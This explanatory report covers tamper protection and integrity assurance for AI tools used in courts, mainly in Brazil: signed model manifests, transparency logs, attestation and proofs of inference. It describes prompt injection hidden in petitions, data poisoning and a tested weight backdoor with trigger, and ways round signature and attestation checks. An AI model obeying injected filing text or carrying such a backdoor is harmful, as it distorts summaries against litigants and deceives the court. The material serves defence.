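# Protecting AI systems from tampering and assuring their integrity in legal settings

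## Tampering, integrity and the places where AI meets the law

Tampering with an AI system means making unauthorised changes to alter what it does. The target may be the model, its training data, the surrounding code, its instructions or its inputs. A system has integrity when nobody has changed it or its data without authorisation.

Engineers protect integrity by making such changes hard to carry out, easy to notice and possible to undo. In legal work, a court, a prosecutor or a defendant may also need to establish, long after the event, that the system behind a particular document was the one somebody had tested and approved. The parties may therefore dispute whether anyone altered the AI system, whether it was sound to begin with, or whether anyone can now show either. Evidence that settles one of these questions often does not settle the others.

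Many newer legal tools contain a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Its weights, often billions of numbers, store what it has learned and determine how it behaves. A programmer can often tell what ordinary software will do by reading its source code, but an engineer who opens the file of weights cannot tell from the numbers what the model will do with a given document, so an altered model looks much like an unaltered one.

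### Integrity, accuracy, secrecy and availability

People most often confuse integrity with accuracy. For *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, Galf (2026) spoke to an aide in a Brazilian state court whose office used AI constantly. The aide had come across a ruling that named witnesses who had no part in the case, and the court had to correct it after one of the parties objected. Nothing in the account points to tampering, and language models can invent names even when they are intact.

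Conversely, an altered system can remain accurate nearly all the time. Suppose someone changes a court's summarising tool so that it omits one line of defence whenever a particular bank is the claimant, and such cases make up 20 of the 10,000 petitions the tool handles in a month. An auditor who checks 100 summaries at random has about an 82% chance (0.998^100) of drawing none of the 20 and so missing the change. An unauthorised change may even improve the tool, as when a technician fixes a fault without approval, but the court's earlier tests then no longer describe the tool its clerks are using.

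Secrecy and availability are also separate from integrity. A sealed petition can leak without any change to the tool, and a server outage makes the tool unavailable without otherwise harming it. A failing disk that scrambles some of the weights does damage integrity, even though nobody has tampered with anything. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) supervises the administration of most of the country's courts. Its technical note on attacks against court AI, *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (June 2026), lists confidentiality, integrity, availability and authenticity as distinct properties that an incident can compromise.

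### A court tool that summarises petitions

The example throughout is an imaginary tool that summarizes petitions for a court. A lawyer files a petition as a PDF. The court's software extracts the text, searches a collection of statutes, precedents and earlier filings for related documents, and gives all of it to a language model with standing instructions on how to write a summary. A clerk receives a page summarizing the facts, the requests and the legal grounds, and the judge reads that page before the petition, or sometimes instead of it.

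Real tools come close to this. Galileu, which reads filings and helps draft decisions, was already in production when the labour courts compiled their inventory in July 2025 (Justiça do Trabalho, *Relatório Executivo*, 2025). Summarium and Origem, which summarise cases and filings, were still in development.

The pipeline covers everything between the raw data and the delivered page: data collection, training, storage, loading, instructions, retrieved documents, inputs and logs. Someone could tamper with any of these stages. In the table, "supplier" means an outside company that trains the general model or publishes software the tool depends on, and "vendor" means the firm that sells the finished tool to the court.

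| Stage | What a tamperer could do | Who is well placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| General training data | Plant text that teaches the model a harmful habit | Anyone whose text the supplier collects; the supplier's staff |
| Extra training on old petitions and their summaries | Slip in summaries that leave out certain arguments | The vendor; insiders who choose the examples |
| Stored weights | Edit the file or swap it for another | The supplier, the vendor, an insider or an intruder with access to the server |
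| Code that loads and runs the model | Add a routine that changes the model or its output | A software supplier, the vendor, an intruder |
| Standing instructions | Add, reword or delete a line | The vendor; the court's own technical staff |
| Retrieval base (the collection the tool searches) | Insert a false precedent or a document with buried commands | Insiders who maintain it; a litigant, where filings flow into it |
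| The petition | Hide instructions to the model inside it | The litigant or the litigant's lawyer |
| Summary and logs | Rewrite the page after delivery; erase the record of it | An insider or an intruder |

The litigant has the least technical access of anyone in the table but the most dependable way in, because a court has to accept filings from people who want to win. An insider can reach several stages at once and remove the traces afterwards. The vendor is harder to classify, because changing the tool is part of its job. If it switches to a cheaper model under the same product name, its managers have authorised the change but the court has not, so for the court the tool has lost its integrity. Anyone claiming that a system is unaltered therefore needs to specify which version they are comparing it with, which body approved that version, and when.

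In practice, the division between court and supplier is seldom clear. Brazil's Supreme Court developed its tool MarIA with technology firms it recruited through a public call, the news site Itabira Online reported. The CNJ's rules let courts build their own tools or buy them. A court that accesses its model over the internet may never hold the weights, in which case it relies on the supplier to know what it is running.

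### Hashes, signatures, poisoned data and injected instructions

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a hash of 64 characters from a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a model of many gigabytes produces a completely different hash, and two files with the same SHA-256 hash are, for practical purposes, identical. The court can record the hash of the model it tested and compute it again in six months to check whether the model has changed. This check works only if nobody has been able to replace the recorded hash as well.

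A digital signature ties a file to whoever approved it. The signer uses a secret key to make a value from the file, usually from its hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed this file and that the file has not changed since. A signature on the summarising tool's weights can show that the vendor released them, but testing is needed to find out whether the model is good.

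Data poisoning happens earlier, before there is a finished model to hash or sign. The attacker places harmful examples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In the court's case, these might be a few hundred old petitions, each paired with a summary that leaves out the defence of limitation (the argument that the claimant sued too late). The model then learns to leave it out. The vendor's signature on the weights will still be genuine, and every later check will correctly show that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

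A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is in the input. The trigger could be an odd phrase or a particular law firm's letterhead. Someone can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or, if they have access to the model's weights, by editing them directly. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

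Prompt injection requires no access to the model. The attacker puts text into material that the model will read, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. This can work because language models receive instructions and the material they read as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. The CNJ listed the places where such text can enter a court's system: the body of a petition, an attachment, a file's metadata, a comment, an invisible layer of the document, an image that the software converts to text, or the retrieval base. Depending on the tool's design, a successful injection can distort a summary, leave out a relevant argument, favour one side's case or change a case's priority. Galf reported that Brazilian lawyers have already put such hidden commands into filings.

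Prompt injection leaves the model's weights untouched, so every hash still matches and every signature still verifies. It counts as tampering because it makes the tool do something the court never approved. Litigants are entitled to put facts and arguments before the court, but not to rewrite the instructions of the court's software. If integrity were defined only by the model file, a tool following a litigant's injected instructions would still count as intact.

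The CNJ also distinguishes injections that extract secrets from those that steer behaviour, and the two need different defences. A filter on the tool's output can block a leaked password or a passage from a sealed case, because someone can specify in advance what to look for. No comparable rule exists for detecting an argument left out of a summary. As the CNJ observed, a summary can look impartial and still have been contaminated by a hidden instruction.

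### Courts, evidence and lawyers' own tools

Legal work relies on software of this kind in three settings, and control over the system differs in each.

Brazil is a useful country to watch because its courts use many AI tools. The CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) counted 157 projects, with 92 finished and in regular use. It classed 82 as generative, meaning they produce text such as summaries and drafts. Judges also use their own tools. Roberto Corcioli Filho, a civil judge in São Paulo, told Galf that his whole team uses Google's Gemini with a prompt that he has refined over time and that includes the legal positions he usually takes. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, another São Paulo judge, pays for Anthropic's Claude and asks it for a draft only after deciding the case. In offices like these, the judge writes the standing instructions, and a central technical department may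 have no copy of them.

More is at stake when software produces evidence, because its output is itself the proof. A program may estimate how likely a suspect is to have contributed to a mixed DNA sample, or an accounting system may report a shortfall that prosecutors attribute to the person at the till. Much of this software has no language model, and some has nothing an engineer would call AI. The same difficulty arises, and it is worse in one respect because the party relying on the result, or a company friendly to that party, often controls the program, while the person it incriminates has never seen its inner workings.

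The AI tools that lawyers use through personal accounts are the hardest to trace. Correio Braziliense's *IA avança sem regras no direito* (2026) reported a survey of Brazilian legal professionals in which 77% used generative AI frequently and 41% said they used it through personal accounts, without the knowledge or consent of their organisations. A firm that does not know about an account cannot check which model it used and has no record of what the lawyer typed.

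Reported use of AI by judges has climbed quickly. In 2024, about half of Brazil's judges and court staff told the CNJ that they had some experience with generative AI, according to Justen's *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juizes Brasileiros* (2026). Cetic.br's *AI is present in six out of ten federal and state public* (2026) found that about 94% of the country's judicial bodies used some kind of AI by 2025. That figure counts institutions, so it includes courts that automate paperwork even if none of their judges has ever asked a chatbot for a draft. In the United States, too, 60% of 112 federal judges surveyed said they used AI in their judicial work, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

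In early December 2026, Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reported the CNJ's latest data, which showed that judges' use of AI had risen sharply but only 5.5% of judges systematically disclosed it. Judges who disclose AI use in only some rulings would not be counted in that 5.5%. Even so, a litigant in Brazil can rarely count on being told. The rules let judges decide whether to disclose their use of AI, though they require courts to log it internally.

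### Contesting an output months later

A litigant cares about the one summary used in their case, whereas most organisations that buy software are content if it works well overall. The litigant may also have no reason to question that summary until the ruling arrives. Suppose the court's tool summarises a petition in March, the judge rules in June, and in October the losing side argues on appeal that the summary left out its main defence. By then the vendor may have updated the model twice, the court may have reworded the instructions, and the collection of documents the tool searches will have grown. Running the petition through the tool again in October would therefore not establish what it produced in March.

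Someone must therefore be able to show which version produced the page the judge read. The CNJ's list of what to preserve after a suspected manipulation includes the original document, hashes of the relevant passages, the versions of the model and the court's standing prompt, the settings, the inputs and outputs, the user who made the request and any active filters. With these, a technician can repeat the run under controlled conditions. The new summary may still be worded differently, because language models commonly choose among likely words partly at random, so keeping the original summary matters as much as being able to repeat the run.

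Engineers call a protected record of this kind an audit log. Its value in court depends on validation, the testing that establishes whether a given version performs as claimed for a given use. A test report on version 3 has little bearing on the appeal, however thorough the testing was, if nobody can show that version 3 was running in March. Because the parties are opponents, a vendor's assurance that nothing changed will not satisfy the side that lost, which needs evidence that it or an expert it trusts can check.

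The CNJ warned that human supervision risks becoming a formality in courts with heavy caseloads unless reviewers have logs, sources and marked uncertainties. But logs cover only the tools that write to them. The state court of Minas Gerais has its own drafting and summarising assistant, which records the judge, the case and the prompts so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened. A judicial aide in the interior of the state told Galf that the office there kept using private tools such as ChatGPT after the assistant's launch, without reporting it. The court's log contains nothing about a ruling prepared that way, and a party who was never told about the chatbot has no reason to ask for any other record.

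## What signatures and hashes prove about a stored model

Anyone who wants to show which model summarised a petition in March must first establish that a stored set of files is exactly version 3. Hashes and signatures are a dependable way to do this. Linux distributions have signed their software packages for decades, and in 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops shared security tools, published a signature format for AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes the format.

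### From a folder of files to a signed manifest

A model is rarely a single file. The court's summarising tool might arrive as thirty files of weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads) and a template that arranges instructions and documents into the model's input. If the vendor signed each file separately, someone could combine genuine weights from version 3 with a genuine configuration from version 2, and every signature would still verify. The OpenSSF format avoids this by putting one signature on a list of all the files, known as a manifest. The procedure has five steps:

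1. The vendor's software computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes the manifest, which pairs each file's name with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files untouched.
4. It submits the signature to a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but that nobody can quietly rewrite, and receives a proof that the entry is there.
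5. Before loading the model, the court's software checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of every file on its own disk and compares each result with the list. It loads the model only if they all match.

Very large files slow down the first and last steps, so the software can cut a file into pieces C₁ to Cₙ, hash them in parallel, and then hash the joined results to get H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins values end to end. A change to any piece still changes the final value.

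The fourth step is optional. The format also accepts company certificates and plain keys without a public log. In every case, the court has to decide beforehand whose signature it will accept, because anyone can produce a valid signature with their own key.

### One changed weight

Suppose an intruder on the court's server alters one weight in the seventeenth of the thirty files. Models commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so the change may amount to one bit in a file of more than four gigabytes. The file's name and size stay the same, but its hash changes completely. For example, the SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello", which differs by one bit in standard computer encoding, begins 185f8db3. When the court's software checks file 17, it finds that the hash differs from the one in the manifest, reports the mismatch and refuses to load the model.

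The intruder may try to hide the change by writing the new hash into the manifest. File 17 then matches again, but the vendor's signature no longer matches the manifest. If the intruder signs the edited manifest with another key, the signature is valid but comes from someone the court does not accept. Deleting the signature works only if the software allows unsigned models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes a check for KServe, a widely used platform for running models, that would block startup after any error, including a missing signature.

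Kliukovkin also describes an attack that this check would miss, in which someone who controls the storage replaces the model with an older one that the vendor signed. If version 2 had a fault that version 3 corrected, the court would be running the faulty model with a valid signature and matching hashes. To prevent this, the court can record the hash of the manifest it approved and accept no other.

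Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, tested these distinctions with a small library that checks a stored model before loading it. Modelstamp can protect its manifest with a secret key that the producer and the checker share. Dhekne scripted eight kinds of substitution, and the library rejected four:

- an altered model with its old manifest
- an altered hash in the manifest
- an unsigned replacement where the checker required a signature
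- a replacement signed with an unknown key

It accepted the other four, as expected from its design. In two of these, the manifest was unsigned, so an attacker could replace it along with the model or edit the description inside it. In the third, Dhekne put back an older signed pair of model and manifest. In the fourth, someone who held the shared key signed a new model. Scripted cases show that the program behaves as designed, but not how often it would stop a real attacker.

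The weakness of shared keys matters most in litigation. If the vendor and the court hold the same secret key, either could have produced the authentication code on the manifest, and the losing party cannot tell which one did. With a public-key signature, only the vendor holds the secret key, and the losing party's expert can check the signature without being able to forge one.

A passed check shows that the files on disk are byte-for-byte identical to those listed in the manifest, and that someone with control of the accepted key or account signed that manifest. It does not show that the model behaves well. Nesbitt writes in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026) that a stored hash shows that the bytes have not changed, but "it can't tell you whether they were ever the right bytes". A signature partly addresses this by identifying who chose the bytes.

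### What a public log adds to a signature

If a thief copies the vendor's signing key, no one can tell the forged signatures from real ones, and the vendor may never learn of them. This is one reason for public logs. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argued in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that technical measures cannot reliably prevent attacks on published models, because many of those attacks rely on stolen credentials or on fooling people. They cited 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the large public site for sharing models. Strangers could have used these tokens to upload models under other people's names. Researchers had also found more than a hundred cases of malware on the site, and models posing as the work of well-known organisations. Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded that publishers should aim to make misconduct visible.

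Web security offers a precedent. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to confirm a website's identity. The response was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that website owners can search for wrongly issued certificates.

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, applies the same idea to software releases and now to models. The vendor's release system creates a new pair of keys and proves its identity through an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for only ten minutes, that ties the public key to that account. The release system signs the manifest, sends the signature and certificate to the log, and can then discard the secret key, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still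 verify the signature after the certificate expires, because proof of the log entry comes with the model. An expert examining the court's tool in October can therefore check a signature made in February.

The log resists rewriting because it hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value remains at the top. Changing any old entry changes the top value, and anyone who kept an earlier copy of that value can notice. To prove that one entry is in the log, the service supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, about 30 for a log of a billion entries.

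The log offers two protections that a signature alone lacks. If the vendor gives one court a special copy of version 3 with a valid log proof, a second entry for version 3 must appear in public. A vendor that watches the log will also see any unauthorized release signed in its name, whether the signer was a thief or a rogue employee. Both protections depend on somebody reading the log. An unread log can still help an investigator afterwards, but the court will get no warning from it before loading the model.

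The signing service can be faulty. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that gave an attacker with one stolen login token permanent signing access, which defeated the purpose of using certificates that expire after ten minutes.

### How long the check takes

Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledged the objection that such measures add too much overhead to be practical, and they measured that overhead. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, their software hashed the 263 gigabytes of files published with Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, in 167 seconds. Signing and logging took less than one second more. When a user checks a model, nearly all the time goes to reading and hashing the files, since the other steps took about six milliseconds.

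A court's server may be slower. Dhekne's library took 3.334 seconds to verify 1 GiB, or about 307 MiB per second. At that rate, checking a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, would take a little over seven minutes. Dhekne's test file was already in the computer's memory cache, so the check would take longer if the model had to be read from a slow disk.

Kliukovkin timed files of that size on a cloud machine with an ordinary disk. Downloading them took 37 minutes. Reading them again afterwards to compute the hashes added almost 20 minutes, or 53%, whereas hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. A court can therefore check a model on delivery with almost no delay. Checking it again at each restart, in case somebody has altered the stored copy, requires another full read of the disk.

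### A signed manifest against a real backdoor

In a September 2026 test, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (*BADENGRAM*, 2026) used the method to plant a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a very large model (176 billion parameters) whose weights anyone can download. They altered only six tensors (blocks of weights), or 0.019% of the model. With the trigger phrase present, the altered model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the requests in one standard test set. Without the phrase, it gave harmful answers to 0.9%, slightly less than the unaltered model did.

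Their verification program compared the files with a signed manifest before loading. It accepted the original model, rejected the altered one and flagged exactly the six tensors they had changed. The location of the change is more useful to an investigator than the predictable rejection, because an expert then knows where to look in a model far too large to inspect weight by weight.

The test also showed that the manifest has to cover every part of the model. This model looks up some of its stored knowledge in a large memory table, and the attack altered only the small component that feeds the table's contents into the rest of the model. The altered version would have passed a check against a manifest that covered only the table or only the main body of the model.

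Fogel and colleagues wrote that their verifier cannot detect a model that was already malicious when its producer signed it, a compromise of the signing or build system, or changes made after the check. If one of the vendor's engineers had planted the same backdoor before release, the verifier would have confirmed that the court had received the backdoored model intact.

### Templates, instructions and compressed copies

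Signatures often cover only part of a tool. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined the common arrangement in which publishers sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files, which people keep editing afterward. An attacker can alter those files without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing the entire release and checking all of it when the model runs would block the attack, but open model sites rarely do so.

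The court's summarising tool has the same gap, and the vendor cannot close it. The court writes the tool's standing instructions and maintains its retrieval base, so the vendor's manifest cannot cover either. The court would need its own signed manifest for both, and a new one whenever its staff reword an instruction or add a precedent.

To run a large model on modest hardware, users often download a quantized copy, compressed by rounding the weights to about four bits each. The developer's signature does not verify this copy, because its weights file differs from the one the developer signed. A third party usually makes the copy and can sign it, but as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, someone who slipped a backdoor into the copy could sign it just as validly. To tie the copy to the original, an independent person must repeat the compression and get exactly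 the same file.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded collections of compressed models in GGUF, a popular format, and 198 met their criteria. None of the 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression with certainty. One cause is that the format has no field for the computing environment that produced the file. Small differences in how a processor rounds its arithmetic can change the stored weights, so two honest people who follow the same steps may get different hashes.

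The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four collections whose publishers had disclosed their inputs, but could not reproduce any of the four-bit files from the published information alone. When they added a compiler setting related to rounding and, for some models, the exact recipe for each block of weights, they rebuilt seven of eight target files bit for bit on a standard type of processor. A single compiler setting also gave identical results on all the machines they tested, with a negligible loss of quality. A court that runs a compressed model could require the vendor to record these details, so that an opposing expert could rebuild the file and compare hashes.

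### Signed records of training data and build steps

A signature on a finished model does not show how it was made. Provenance attestations, which are signed statements about where a file came from, can supply some of that information. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, distinguishes them from ordinary signatures. For ordinary software, an attestation can name the source code, its exact revision and the automated process that built the release. Someone who uploads a release with a stolen token gets the same signature from the distribution site as the real project would, but an attestation can expose a release that did not come from the project's own build process. If the attacker has taken over that process, the attestation will look genuine too.

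The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, proposed extending these records to models. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim states which process and inputs produced the model. A property claim might report the model's score on a particular test. Each claim names the person or organisation making it, and users decide whose claims to accept.

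For the summarising tool, the vendor could sign a statement that version 3 was built from a named general model, a set of petitions and a revision of the training code, each identified by its hash. An independent laboratory could sign a separate statement that version 3, also identified by its hash, omitted a defence in, say, 4 of 500 test petitions. This would tie the validation report to exact files instead of a product name.

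CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, since an insider could alter it in between. It describes three stages of adoption: signing individual models, linking each derived model's signature to those of its predecessors, and keeping detailed records that software can check against an organisation's rules. In September 2025 the OpenSSF software still handled only model signatures, and its developers planned to add signed provenance.

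A signed claim can still be false. CoSAI's remedy is for users to stop trusting a signer they catch lying, but this works only if someone can detect the lie. Vendors seldom let outsiders see their training data, so claims about the data are among the hardest to check.

Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed a partial solution. Before releasing a model, the developer publishes a commitment, which is a short value computed from the whole training set. The developer can later prove whether a particular item was in the committed set without revealing anything else in it. For example, if an investigator suspected that training on a doctored petition had caused the model to omit a defence, the developer could prove whether the petition was in the set without disclosing other people's cases.

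The investigator would need to know which petition to ask about, and might need its exact text, since changing a comma could make it a different item. The commitment also does not prove that the developer trained the model on that set and nothing else. Cryptographic proofs of training could settle that, but Meiklejohn and colleagues reported that nobody had yet shown that such proofs work on large models with reasonable overhead.

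### How widely publishers sign models

A few publishers routinely sign their models, but signing is rare elsewhere. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the OpenSSF format. OpenSSF reported in a case study that Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, has tried a prototype that signs models automatically on upload.

Hugging Face is far larger, with more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The site has long let authors sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but studies from 2023 and 2024 cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found such signatures on fewer than 2% of models. Those studies predate the OpenSSF format, so they don't measure its adoption, but they suggest that few authors sign when signing takes extra effort. The main public collection of Python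 software offered a similar option, but few authors used it, outsiders could not verify many of the signatures, and the maintainers withdrew it in 2023. Automatic signing at upload, as in the Kaggle prototype, would remove most of the extra effort.

A signature gives no protection if the recipient doesn't check it. In July 2026 Kliukovkin wrote that operators who download models to their servers still had to set up verification by hand, and the KServe proposal was still under review. Under that proposal, the system checks the files once, when it first prepares to run the model. If the model program later crashes and restarts on its own, it reads the same stored files without another check, and anyone who gained write access in the meantime could have changed them.

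## Checking which model is actually running

A startup check covers the model's files on disk. The model that writes the summary is a copy of those files in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a large model's arithmetic. Someone can change that copy without changing the files or their hashes.

### From the disk to the GPU

Security engineers call the interval between checking something and using it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes how this gap arises with large models. The server's main processor hashes the files, then sends the weights over a connection to the GPU, which runs the model. An attacker who can write to the GPU's memory or interfere with the connection can alter the weights after the hash has matched. A malicious device plugged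 into the server or a program that exploits a memory bug could do this.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel proposed hashing the model on the GPU. The software hashes the model in pieces, as signing software can, and arranges the hashes in a tree, so after an update it needs to rehash only the branches that changed. In one of their examples, the software rechecks a running model every 30 seconds.

Their threat model assumes that the operating system, storage, network and other customers' programs on the same machine may be hostile, but that the chips and the companies that certify them can be trusted. But protection against a hostile operating system depends on an Intel feature that extends the processor's protected area to the GPU, and they listed hardware attestation and tamper-proof checking as future capabilities. Until those are available, an intruder who controls the operating system could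 make the checking program report a match regardless of what it found.

Spoczynski and Melara say that checking a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on the main processor and seconds on a GPU. The GPU figure is plausible because the connection they describe carries 32 gigabytes per second, which would move the model in just over three seconds. Their claim of less than a millisecond per gigabyte can only apply to data already in the GPU's memory. The GPU's advantage is also smaller against a well-equipped server, since the signing software that Meiklejohn and colleagues timed processed 100 gigabytes in about a minute on ordinary processors. The sample code for PyTorch, a common toolkit for running models, hashes the file and then reads it from disk again to load the model, which leaves a small gap in which someone could swap the file.

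### Substitution by the provider

When another company runs the model, the court can't confirm which model is running by checking its own server. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might run in place of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a model from another family, or a version with extra training. The substitution may be unintentional.

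A provider can also cut costs without changing the model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists shorter hidden instructions, a smaller allowance for reasoning, cached answers to similar requests, and a truncated context, where the provider drops part of the input. In the court's case, the last pages of a long petition might never reach the model, and the summary would read well but omit any defence those pages contained.

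Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that judging a model by its output is unreliable, even when the answers are good. A court can ask for hardware or mathematical evidence, or test the service with its own queries.

### Attestation by the hardware

Attestation starts with a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip, together with a certificate for the matching public key. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the first piece of firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) before running it. That firmware hashes the next program before handing over control, and this process repeats through the operating system to the program that serves the model, which hashes the weights as it loads them.

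The chip keeps the results in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. For each new component, it computes

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component)),

so the final value depends on every component and on their order. The court's software then sends a random number, and the chip signs the register together with that number, which stops the provider from replaying an old attestation. The court checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the register with the value it expects for the approved software and version 3 of the model. The GPU has its own firmware, and the evidence has to cover that too.

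Attestation identifies the model on a server, but a litigant needs to know which model produced a particular summary. To link the two, the serving program can create a new key pair in protected memory, include the public key in the attestation, and use the private key to sign each petition together with its summary. An expert could then check in October that the attested program had signed the March summary.

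Attestation records what the server loaded, so if an intruder later exploits a bug in the approved program, the register still holds the approved value. Attestation also does not cover the court's standing instructions or retrieved documents unless the serving program hashes them. Song objects that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys, firmware and defences against leaks, and that it limits the service to particular GPUs, excluding Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

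Since 2025, academic researchers have published physical attacks that weaken this trust. The attacker puts a small, fairly cheap device between the processor and its memory modules, then observes or manipulates the encrypted traffic. Some of these attacks recovered the keys used to sign attestations. Anyone who has such a key can produce a valid attestation for software that never ran in protected memory. Chip makers generally don't claim that their designs stop physical attacks of this sort.

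Attestation therefore protects better against a remote intruder than against the company that houses the server. If the losing party accuses that company, the party's expert will want to know who had access to the machine room. Attestation still suits many ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes using it to show that encrypted data is readable only on servers that pass the check.

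### Proofs that an output came from the committed weights

A cryptographic proof of inference (running a model on an input) needs no trusted chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights and sends a proof with each output. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) defines the check as accepting when some weights W match the commitment Com(W) and make the declared architecture A produce output y from input x. Those weights could belong to a poor model, or even one that does little computing, so the court still has to tie the commitment to the version it tested.

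Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take far less computation than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose A and B each have 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, and the provider claims that their product is C. Recomputing the product in the standard way takes 125 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column r of 5,000 numbers and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes 75 million. If C is wrong, and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near 2³¹, the two results match at most about once in two billion tries.

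*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system based on a more general technique, the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a prover's claim about the sum of an enormous table without adding it up. The table contains a formula's values for every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. In each round, the prover sends a short formula in one variable. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous claim, then replaces the variable with a random number. A table of about a billion entries has 30 variables, so it takes 30 rounds and leaves one value to check against the commitment. A prover who lies about the sum must send a false formula to pass the next check, and escapes detection only if a random number is one of the few values at which the false formula and the true one agree.

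The prover can generate those random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far. It then doesn't need to exchange messages with a verifier, and an opposing expert can check the proof years later without seeing the weights.

Solberg's system also has to rule out wraparound. Arithmetic modulo a prime p treats 5 and p + 5 as the same number, so a verifier that doesn't check for wraparound could accept a result that is off by p. Solberg's p is about 2³¹, and a single model step that adds up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2²⁹. The system therefore limits every quantity to keep it below p.

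### What the proofs cost

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still called proofs of this type infeasible for large models. The figures at the time supported that view. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, an earlier system, at 388 seconds for one inference by Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. As late as September, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reported about 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model from 2019, with an input of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) on ordinary processors.

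By November 2026, Solberg's system could prove a run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. That is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and the proof costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Proving a run of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds.

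A court that summarises 10,000 petitions a month, at 4,096 tokens each, could afford to prove every summary. The proofs would cost about $640 and take one GPU 11 days, though they would fill some 1.3 tebibytes of storage. Solberg's version of the model always gives the same output for the same input and random seed, so the vendor could instead keep each input and seed and prove only the summaries that somebody contests.

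However, the proof covers a model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic, so the court would have to run that version. When the original and rewritten versions of Qwen2.5-32B each chose the most likely next token, they agreed at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The rewritten versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A court should validate the rewritten model separately from the original.

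Each of Solberg's proofs also reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 of them would leak secret weights. At 10,000 petitions a month, that would take two months, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in the same month, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, with proofs of about 18.8 MB. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times.

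Solberg also compared what the two systems prove. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, and an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. If someone cuts a reply short, FlashProve still accepts it as a shorter reply. Solberg's proof includes the rule that decides when the model stops, which matters when a summary is missing its last paragraph. Solberg has an interest in the comparison, but the difference follows from what each system is designed to prove.

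### Proving a sample of the computation

Song's system lets the provider run its model unchanged and proves only random samples of the work. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, k samples catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. With σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, the chance of missing it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. If a dishonest provider tries 2⁶⁴ times, the chance that any attempt goes undetected is still only around 2⁻⁴¹.

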